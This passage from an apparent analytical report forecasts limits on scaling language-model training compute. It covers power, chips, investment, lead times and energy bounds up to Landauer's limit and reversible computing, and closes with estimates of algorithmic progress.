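| Power, several sites | 2–45 GW | About 26% of US capacity for AI | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10–40% of world stock, with 80% of it for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | At most nine months | Does not apply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The supply of data would allow a training run of anywhere from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a range too wide to help much in estimating the limit. Power is the tightest constraint, followed by chips. Considering all four constraints together, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030.

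### Later estimates

Estimates from 2025 were similar. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, extrapolated trends in compute, money, chips and energy. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time. These figures agree if the largest models of 2025 used 10²⁶ FLOP, but 10²⁹ is only 200 times the compute used for Grok 4.

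The study estimated that the hardware would cost about $200 billion, the same as in the 2024 projection, and need about 10 GW of power. Epoch AI found no technical obstacle that would clearly end the trend before 2030, and considered investment the largest uncertainty. If developers' revenue kept tripling each year, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars in time to cover the cost, but investors have to commit the money before they see that revenue.

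Epoch AI also produced a power forecast with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry. They estimated the growth in power by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. For example, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, efficiency by 40% and duration by 15%, power grows by 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8 times a year. In their full forecast, the power drawn by the largest runs grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, from just over 100 MW to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast only demand, not whether anyone could supply that much power, and they were least sure of the upper end.

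#### Training across many sites

If no single site can supply 10 GW, a developer could use many smaller ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out an example with 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A data centre next to each plant would hold a copy of the model and process its own part of every batch. The sites would then combine the resulting adjustments to the model over a 4,800 km loop of optical fibre before starting the next batch.

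In the example, the delay would add at most five days to a 100-day run, even if the chips did nothing while they waited. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites have about 4.8 seconds to process each batch. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and sending all the adjustments over a link of 6 petabits per second (30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable) brings the total delay to about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and their servers.

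Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer large campuses, which are easier to operate. A network of sites has more points of failure and needs permits from many authorities. But utilities are more willing to sign contracts for smaller loads, and a request to connect more than 200 MW to the US grid takes over 55 months to process. Decentralised training therefore makes the power limit less strict, because a developer that can't find 5 GW in one place can split the training run across several sites.

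The example run uses 3.7 million Nvidia chips of the 2025 generation and draws 10 GW for 100 days. It reaches 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a quarter of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching the full amount requires better chips, a longer run or more power.

It also assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, about 18 times larger than in the 2024 latency estimate. This figure is extrapolated from newer research suggesting that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training data. If this is right, the formula in the latency estimate gives a limit about 100 times higher, and latency might not rule out the tenfold target. But DeepSeek-V3, the real model Epoch AI gives for comparison, was trained on batches of at most 63 million tokens.

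#### A government-scale project

A government could also try to reach this scale sooner. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a US project that pools private companies' chips and spends the same share of national output as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, or about $244 billion a year today). It estimates that the project could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 GW. At 40% utilisation and 8-bit precision, these chips would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The United States already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which the government could direct to the project.

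Berg and Ho did not predict that such a project would happen. They also warned that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt one, could cut off the supply of chips. Developers normally test new methods on runs of intermediate size, and spending more money can't easily speed up that testing.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the industry's capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, about four times the hypothetical Apollo-sized budget. That total covers many companies, which spend it on much more than training.

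### What companies had built by late 2026

The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

If the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029. The 2024 projection's median of 100 million for one run would be 13% of that stock. At 1,300 watts per H100-equivalent, the stock at the end of 2025 draws about 26 GW. Even with efficiency improving by 40% a year, 780 million would draw about 260 GW, whereas Epoch AI and EPRI considered a world total of over 100 GW plausible by 2030. Either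 power would have to grow much faster than that, or the growth in chips would have to slow, which agrees with the 2024 finding that power is the tightest constraint.

Single sites have also grown quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record computing capacity of a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million in July. The site was the world's largest by November, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

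The record for power has doubled only every ten months, which means it has grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, compared with 3.3 for doubling every seven months. The ratio of these factors is about 1.4, as one would expect if chips become 40% more efficient each year. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents probably draws a little over 1 GW, so a campus has reached the low end of the 2024 range more than three years early.

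Companies plan much larger sites. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, although the largest site would have about 5 million by then if the recent trend had continued. Hyperion could perform 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in nine months. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months after Hyperion, one site would have the equivalent of 16 million H100s by the spring of 2029, enough to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months.

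Developers' budgets are growing at similar rates. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a page that collects its measurements, lists annual growth of fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

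### Why the largest known runs have grown more slowly

In July 2025, Berg and Ho counted Grok 3 as the largest training run to date, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest published figure is now 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, although undisclosed runs could be considerably larger.

Developers already have enough chips for larger training runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 20,000 H100-years, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have delivered in about four days. If OpenAI had put a third of those chips into one run for two months, it would have reached 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about five times the record. Developers evidently use most of their compute for other purposes.

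One of these is inference, which means running finished models for users. The evidence on its share is patchy. Epoch AI found in 2025 that inference had received 60% to 80% of the compute at large developers, while the study with EPRI estimated a roughly equal split of power between training, experiments and inference. On either estimate, training gets far less than the 80% that the 2024 projection assumed. An analysis from May 2026 that Epoch AI summarises also suggests that demand for inference is outgrowing supply.

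Experiments take another large part of developers' compute. Developers run many smaller tests to decide how to train a model, and they train some models that they never release. A March 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* concluded that final training runs account for a minority of what developers spend on compute for research and development.

Within the final run, pre-training also shares compute with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that developers might soon spend as much on training after the pre-training stage as on pre-training itself. A developer can then double its total training compute without enlarging the pre-training run, which is the only stage that directly minimises next-token loss. Longer runs also add little to the growth in compute now, since the length of frontier runs seems to have settled at around two months.

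Ownership of AI chips is also more spread out than the 2024 projection assumed. Epoch AI's central estimate then was that the largest owner, Google, had a third of all AI chips and could use most of them for one training run. But Google also rents out chips and runs other services, and Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had only 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, roughly a tenth of the chips in operation. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute that year.

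This leaves some room for training runs to catch up by taking a larger share. *AI in 2030* estimated that a frontier run used about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity while it was under way. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, that share nearly doubles every year and would take about three and a half years to reach the 26% assumed in 2024. But a developer with a tenth of the world's chips that put 80% of them into one run would use only 8% of the world's capacity, a share that would be reached in less than two years. From then on, training runs could grow only as fast as the developer's own stock of chips.

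### Longer lead times

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of that stock would slow as well. It reasoned that investors don't know how profitable larger models will be, so they are likely to pay for a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting models to reach the market, and then decide about the next one, rather than pay for a thousandfold increase at once. This cycle takes longer for larger investments because the developer first has to wait for construction.

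| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

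OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. However, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Allowing for these longer lead times, Epoch AI expected such a cluster around 2035.

The hardware for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost $200 billion, which is close to the level at which developers need new chip factories. If those factories take four to five years to build, construction has to start in 2025 or 2026 for a run in 2030.

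Lead times can be shorter than the table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, although one to two years is more typical. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors may find ways to judge a model's returns before it goes on sale. Epoch AI acknowledged that the effect could be half as large as it estimated, but still expected a slowdown.

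The figures for 2026 don't clearly show a slowdown. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing threefold a year, faster than the 2.2-fold growth in the original argument. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's expansion that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Further growth would then depend increasingly on borrowing, cash reserves or outside investors, who have more reason to wait for results. The argument is also still largely untested, because the longest lead times apply to investments that developers are only now beginning to make.

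### How far the targets remain

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses 400 times as much compute as the starting run. The scaling-law fits give compute exponents of 0.154 and 0.178, so reducible loss falls by a factor of 400^0.154 = 2.5 or 400^0.178 = 2.9. The next table repeats the calculation for the other limits in the 2024 projection.

| Largest run (FLOP) | Basis | Compute relative to the starting run | Cut in reducible loss, 2022 fit | Cut in reducible loss, refit |
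|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁸ | Lower end for power, several sites | 40 times | 1.8 times | 1.9 times |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | Overall projection | 400 times | 2.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 2 × 10³⁰ | Upper end for power, several sites | 4,000 times | 3.6 times | 4.4 times |
| 5 × 10³⁰ | Upper end for chips | 10,000 times | 4.1 times | 5.2 times |
| 10³² | Upper end for latency | 200,000 times | 6.5 times | 8.8 times |

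None of these runs reaches the tenfold target, not even one limited only by latency, with unlimited power and chips. The figures also depend on developers finding enough suitable data, and a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 0.7 to 3 quadrillion tokens.

Epoch AI expects a model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to improve on GPT-4's abilities about as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-2's. The model's loss would still be 0.016 to 0.034 nats per token above the minimum. An ideal judge would need only about 50 to 110 tokens to recognise its text with 90% confidence, compared with 21 to 37 for the starting run.

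| Target | Cut in reducible loss still needed after 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Further increase in compute | Years after 2030 at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.4 to 4 times | 1,000 to 8,000 times | 5 to 6.5 |
| Hundredfold | 34 to 40 times | 4 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁰ times | 14 to 17 |
| Long-document | 900 to 1,900 times | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10²¹ times | 28 to 36 |

The last column assumes that compute keeps growing at its historical rate. A training run large enough for the tenfold target would then come in the mid-2030s, but the size of the world economy makes it very unlikely that growth could continue at that rate for so long.

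## Limits after 2030: the economy, energy and physics

Companies will invest about $1 trillion in AI in 2026, or 0.9% of world output, according to Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026). The tenfold target needs 1,000 to 8,000 times the compute of the largest run projected for 2030. That increase could come from a combination of spending a larger share of world output, growth in output, and chips that do more computation per dollar and per joule.

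### How long spending can keep growing

For a while, leading developers can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In its example, their compute quadruples each year while the world's stock triples. Starting from a 20% share, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could hardly grow faster than the world's stock.

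To keep up fourfold annual growth, the whole industry would then have to quadruple its purchases of compute every year. AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow by a factor of 4/1.3, or about three. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $29 trillion in 2030, and by 2032 it would exceed today's world output. Epoch AI makes the milder claim that spending would have to more than double each year. Even if spending only doubled each year, it would pass today's world output in 2034. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the economy dramatically.

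Past investment booms suggest a much lower ceiling. Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to reach 1.3% of world output in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028, and notes that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Spending that triples every year would go from 0.9% to 5%, a 5.6-fold increase, in about 19 months.

Spending is already growing by much less than threefold a year. AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* puts growth at 85% in 2024 and 76% in 2026, and forecasts that it will keep falling until 2030. AllianceBernstein also notes that AI companies tend to underestimate their own spending, and that one technology executive has suggested $4 trillion for 2030. That would be about 3.6% of today's world output, near the middle of the historical range.

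Compute would still increase if spending stopped growing, because developers would add chips faster than old ones wore out for some years, and each new generation of chips would be better than the last. Epoch AI therefore expects a slowdown but sees no reason to predict that progress would stop.

### Forecasts of slower growth after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028*, a LessWrong post by Nesov (2025), estimates how large this slowdown could be by comparing the clusters available for the largest training runs. The cluster OpenAI planned for 2026 is about 160 times as fast as the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022, an increase by a factor of 3.55 a year. Most of this increase came from spending, which was growing by a factor of 2.35 a year.

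At that pace a cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably could not happen without a transformative commercial success. If spending levelled off after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as chips became cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. In this projection, computing speed rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that increase at the slower rate would take 22 years, until 2050.

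In the comments on the post, Nesov allowed for spending to grow by about 10% a year in the long run. This raises the growth of compute to about 1.55 times a year and brings the date forward to 2045. A commenter got nearly the same rate by assuming that chip production grows by 30% a year and the efficiency of each chip by 20%.

Nesov's 2028 cluster could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A further 2,000-fold increase would give 10³² FLOP, half the lower estimate for the tenfold target. If growth continued at the same rates, developers would reach that target between about 2047 and 2058, compared with the mid-2030s at fourfold annual growth.

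Even these rates may be too high. Another commenter on Nesov's post pointed out that chipmakers pay for the research behind better chips from their sales, so improvements could slow if spending on chips stopped growing. Nesov replied that the price of computing has followed its trend through many changes in technology, and that there is little evidence that spending on this scale drives that trend. If growth slowed from 1.4 times a year to 1.2, compute would grow about 55-fold in 22 years instead of roughly 1,600-fold.

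OpenAI's own plans suggest that compute growth will slow at about the same time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, converted the company's projected spending to 2030 into compute, assuming that prices keep falling at their 2018–2025 rate. On this projection, compute grows roughly on trend until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their model, AI systems first complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 without the slowdown.

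The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the slowdown could come sooner. Many companies still struggle to use AI well, so the returns on investments of hundreds of billions of dollars are uncertain. If revenue falls short, investors may cut back before the size of the economy limits them.

### If AI speeds up the economy

These forecasts assume the economy grows at roughly its usual rate. If AI can do a large share of human work, it could raise output, and the extra output could pay for more chips. In GATE, an economic model built around this loop, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, or 23% of world output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls this result dubious, given how uncertain the returns are.

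Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. But the loop requires the world's total output to rise, and customers may be paying Anthropic by spending less on other things.

The rise would also have to be very large to sustain the present pace. If world output grew by 30% a year, about ten times its usual rate, and chips kept getting 30% more cost-effective annually, a fixed share of output would buy 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7 times, as much compute each year. Output would have to triple annually for the same share to buy four times as much compute each year. AI might also speed up chip design and manufacturing, which would make computing cheaper and lower this requirement, but nobody has measured an effect of that size.

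Rapid economic growth would still make the tenfold target much more affordable. At the hardware and electricity prices assumed for 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $16 billion, and reaching the target would cost $16 trillion to $130 trillion. That range runs from about 15% to more than 100% of today's annual world output. Nine years of 30% annual growth would make the economy about ten times larger, and reaching the target would then cost between 1.5% and 12% of a year's output.

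### The limit for conventional chips

The energy a run needs depends on how efficient chips become. Nearly all of today's processors use CMOS, a way of building circuits from pairs of silicon transistors. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the most floating-point operations per joule that such a chip could perform. They considered 4-bit arithmetic, which uses less energy than more precise arithmetic and which some researchers have proposed for training.

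They added up two uses of energy in each operation. The first is switching transistors, which takes the number of switches multiplied by the energy per switch. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so the minimum is 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. Each switch takes between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. At best, an operation therefore takes 30 × 3 × 10⁻²⁰ = 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which allows about 10¹⁸ operations per joule. At worst, a joule allows about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

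The other use of energy is charging the wires that connect the transistors. This energy is the product of the wires' capacitance per metre, their average length, their number and the square of the voltage. Shrinking transistors shortens the wires but hardly changes their capacitance per metre, which has stayed about the same since at least 2007. Lowering the voltage saves a great deal of energy, but below about 0.1 volts the circuits become too unreliable to be practical. Ho and colleagues also found that current leaking through idle transistors would probably be negligible.

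They then repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from its range and calculated the total. The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way. Energy per operation rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is 16 times lower, at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or about 207 times the efficiency of an H100.

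The paper gives a range for the wires of 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. This follows from multiplying by the voltage once, but the formula squares the voltage, which gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. If the simulation contains the same error, the true limit could be a few times higher, which is within the stated uncertainty.

These figures describe a chip at full speed. A data centre with H100s at 40% utilisation does about 4.7 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule, including the energy for cooling and networking. Multiplying by 207 gives about 10¹⁴, which is a reasonable central figure for the best conventional data centre. Training entirely in 4-bit numbers, with no energy lost to idle time or cooling, would raise that figure almost 50-fold. The assumed efficiency for 2030 is 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, so conventional hardware could still become about 65 times more efficient after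 that date.

At the recent improvement rates of 26% to 40% a year, chips would reach the full 207-fold gain between about 2038 and 2045, 16 to 23 years after the H100's launch in 2022. Cheaper manufacturing could continue to lower prices, but not below the cost of electricity. With chips at the limit and electricity at 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for the tenfold target would cost about $50 billion to $390 billion.

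### Landauer's bound

Any chip that computes in the ordinary way must release a minimum amount of heat, a limit the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. *Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) explains why. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states of a closed system can never develop into the same state. When a computer erases a bit, a 0 and a 1 both seem to become, say, a 0. The information about the bit's original value must therefore still exist somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat.

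Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives this minimum as 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature and notes that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as this saves.

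A floating-point operation requires many erasures because a circuit carries it out in many small steps. To multiply two 4-bit numbers, for example, a circuit forms 16 products of single bits and then adds them with carries. Whenever a gate computes an intermediate value, it overwrites its value from the previous calculation, which erases up to a bit. With 30 erasures, the bound is about 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation, or 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule.

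Real devices need more energy than the Landauer bound even for a single bit, because random thermal motion would constantly flip bits stored with so little. Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much, and wires and control circuits account for the rest of the excess. At the typical limit found by Ho and colleagues, a 4-bit operation would still use about 75,000 times the bound for one bit. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) estimates that conventional computers use around 10⁸ times the bound for each bit they discard.

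The next table gives the energy for each target, with the refit again supplying the lower figure in each range.

| Target | 2030 efficiency (TWh) | Limit for conventional chips (TWh) | Landauer's bound, 30 erasures per FLOP (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 36,000 to 290,000 | 560 to 4,400 | 0.005 to 0.04 |
| Hundredfold | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ to 9 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁸ to 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 1,900 to 120,000 |
| Long-document | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ to 9 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ to 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁶ |

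With the best conventional chips, the tenfold target would take 2% to 15% of the electricity the world generates in a year, so energy alone does not rule it out. The hundredfold target would take at least 7,000 years of the world's electricity generation.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer would use operations that can run backwards, so that every state has exactly one predecessor. Because it couldn't erase its intermediate results, they would soon fill its memory. Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett solved this by having the computer copy out the final answer and then run the calculation in reverse, which clears the intermediate results without losing information.

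The circuits must also change their voltages gradually. An ordinary circuit changes them abruptly and loses the stored energy as heat, while a gradual, or adiabatic, circuit recovers most of it. The more slowly such a computer runs, the less heat it emits (Quanta Magazine, 2025). If heat per operation falls in proportion to speed, ten chips at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one chip at full speed and use a tenth of the energy. This suits AI training, which already divides its work among many chips.

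Reversible computing also lets large machines use more of their volume. A computer has to get rid of its heat through its outer surface, so Earley finds that the speed of a large irreversible computer can grow only in proportion to its surface area. The speed of the best possible reversible computer grows with the square root of the product of its surface area and volume. Making a spherical computer 100 times wider would therefore raise its maximum speed by a factor of 100,000 if it were reversible, rather than 10,000.

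Frank describes a design for mechanical logic made of diamond-like molecules. Nobody can manufacture such a device yet, but its inventors calculate that one gate operation would release 3.9 × 10⁻²⁶ joules, about 1/74,000 of Landauer's bound. At 100 gate operations per FLOP, the hundredfold target would take 0.09 to 5 TWh, less than a large power station generates in a year.

Engineers have built much more modest devices. Small superconducting circuits have operated with less heat per device than the bound, which supports the principle, but Markov writes that they apparently fail to scale. In August 2025 Vaire Computing, a company that Earley co-founded and where Frank works, tested a silicon chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with a power supply that recycles energy. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This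 experimental computer chip reuses energy*. That is about 1.4 times as much computation per joule, roughly the improvement ordinary AI chips make in a year.

The computation was also very simple. Earley told eeNews Europe (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*) that the logic on the company's first chip consists of shift registers, which pass bits along a line, and adders. Nobody has yet demonstrated a reversible processor that is large enough for AI training and still saves energy when its power supply, memory and connections are included. Frank lists other requirements, including very precise oscillators to drive the circuits, new design tools and probably new kinds of devices, since the silicon versions may be too slow.

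Slow chips also cost money. Ho and colleagues calculated that running an H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, a tenth of the chip's price at the time. At those prices, buying ten times as many chips to save 90% of the electricity would cost far more than it saved. Reversible computing becomes attractive only when chips are much cheaper or energy is the binding constraint.

### Electricity, sunlight and the Sun

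Sunlight is by far the largest energy flow on Earth. At Earth's distance, each square metre facing the Sun receives about 1,361 watts. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or 1.5 billion TWh a year. This is about 50,000 times the world's annual electricity generation. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in total, about two billion times as much as reaches Earth.

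Data centres in orbit could collect sunlight almost continuously and would not compete for land or grid connections, but they would not reduce the energy needed to reach a target. At the limit for conventional chips, a year-long run for the tenfold target draws 63 to 510 GW. To supply this power in orbit near Earth, solar panels that convert 30% of sunlight would have to cover about 160 to 1,200 square kilometres. The satellites would also need radiators, because in a vacuum they can lose heat only by radiating it. At room temperature, a flat radiator that emits from both sides sheds about 900 watts per square metre, so the radiators would cover another 70 to 550 square kilometres.

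### A ladder of budgets

The next table shows what a single training run could achieve with various budgets. The first budget is the cost of the run projected for 2030, and the others are each for one year. One estimate assumes 2030 efficiency, and the other assumes the efficiency limit for conventional chips. A target counts as reached if the budget covers the compute the scaling law gives for it.

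| Budget | FLOP at 2030 efficiency | Targets reached | FLOP at the limit for conventional chips | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 projection (36 TWh, $16 billion) | 2 × 10²⁹ | None | 1.3 × 10³¹ | None |
| 1% of world output ($1.1 trillion) | 1.4 × 10³¹ | None | 9 × 10³² | Tenfold on the refit only |
| 10% of world output ($11 trillion) | 1.4 × 10³² | None | 9 × 10³³ | Tenfold |
| All world electricity (30,000 TWh) | 1.7 × 10³² | None | 1.1 × 10³⁴ | Tenfold |
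| All sunlight reaching Earth | 8 × 10³⁶ | Tenfold | 5 × 10³⁸ | Tenfold; hundredfold on the refit only |
| The Sun's entire output | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | Tenfold and hundredfold; long-document on the refit only | 1.2 × 10⁴⁸ | Tenfold and hundredfold; long-document on the refit only |

The two rows for world output are scaled up from the $16 billion cost of the 2030 run, on the assumption that the more efficient chips also make computing cheaper by the same factor of 65. If chips became more efficient but not much cheaper, spending 1% of world output would not reach any target. At late-2026 rental prices, it would buy only about 10³⁰ FLOP.

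With 2030 efficiency, a year of the world's electricity falls short of the refit's tenfold target by less than 20%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. At the efficiency limit for conventional chips, the same electricity would supply 1.1 × 10³⁴ FLOP, but the hundredfold target requires about 7,000 times more, even under the refit.

A single run costing 1% of world output would cost about as much as the whole AI industry invests in 2026. At 2030 efficiency, it would also use 2,500 TWh, about 8% of the world's annual electricity.

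The upper rungs assume that a builder could convert all the sunlight into electricity and use every joule for training. A machine that captured the Sun's whole output would also be slow to coordinate. If its parts surrounded the Sun at Earth's distance, a signal would take about 17 minutes to cross the machine, so it could combine results from all its parts only about 30,000 times a year. Ordinary training combines results after every batch. At 30,000 batches a year, the long-document target would need batches of more than 10¹⁸ tokens, even on the refit.

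Every target marked as reached also depends on the power law holding far beyond the largest existing runs, which no one has tested, and on developers finding enough text.

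## How better algorithms change the requirement

The budgets above assume that developers keep using today's training methods. A better method reaches the same loss with fewer operations, so the loss depends on effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the base year of 2025, when the starting run took place.

### Constant, exponent and floor

In the law L = E + K·C^(−κ), a new method can lower K, raise κ or change E.

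A better algorithm lowers K if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If that factor is 100, the compute required to reach any given loss falls by that much, but the reducible loss of a run with fixed compute only halves.

Raising κ makes the curve steeper, which reduces the required compute more for stricter targets. The size of the reduction also depends on where the new curve crosses the old one. The table gives the required increase in compute over the starting run, in orders of magnitude.

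| Method | Tenfold | Hundredfold | Long-document |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.15 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 24.5 |
| κ = 0.15 with a hundredfold saving | 4.7 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| κ = 0.20, curves cross at the starting run | 5.0 | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| κ = 0.20, curves cross at a millionth of its compute | 3.5 | 8.5 | 16.9 |

If the curves cross at the starting run, the higher exponent cuts the required compute by a factor of 46 at the tenfold target, which is less than the hundredfold saving, and by a factor of about 2,000 at the hundredfold target. If the curves cross at a much smaller run, the new method has already halved the reducible loss at the starting run's compute.

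Some changes, such as lengthening the context, alter E, the minimum loss itself. Ferbach and colleagues cite studies of natural language in which the entropy of the next token falls with context length T roughly as T^(−0.12). If all of the entropy fell at that rate, a context ten times longer would lower a minimum of 1.69 nats by about 0.4, nearly five times the reducible loss of the starting run. The true effect is probably smaller, because the entropy may level off above zero. Either way, the model's loss could fall while its gap to the minimum grew, because the model would have to learn to use the more distant text to reach the new minimum.

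Better data can have a similar effect. A developer who filters out garbled web pages trains on more predictable text, which has a lower floor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that results from different datasets are hard to compare because this kind of measure depends on the text. Only a lower K or a higher κ, measured on the same text, brings a model closer to the targets.

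### How fast algorithms have improved

The usual figure of three times a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard texts and fitted scaling laws that account for improvements in algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^(12/8)). Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year.

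Anson Ho, the lead author, has since criticised this method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that it assumes all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any one time, which is clearly false. He cites an argument that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that differences in developers' own technology changed the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to 61. In its data, shared algorithmic progress contributed a factor of 7.5, while the compute used at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

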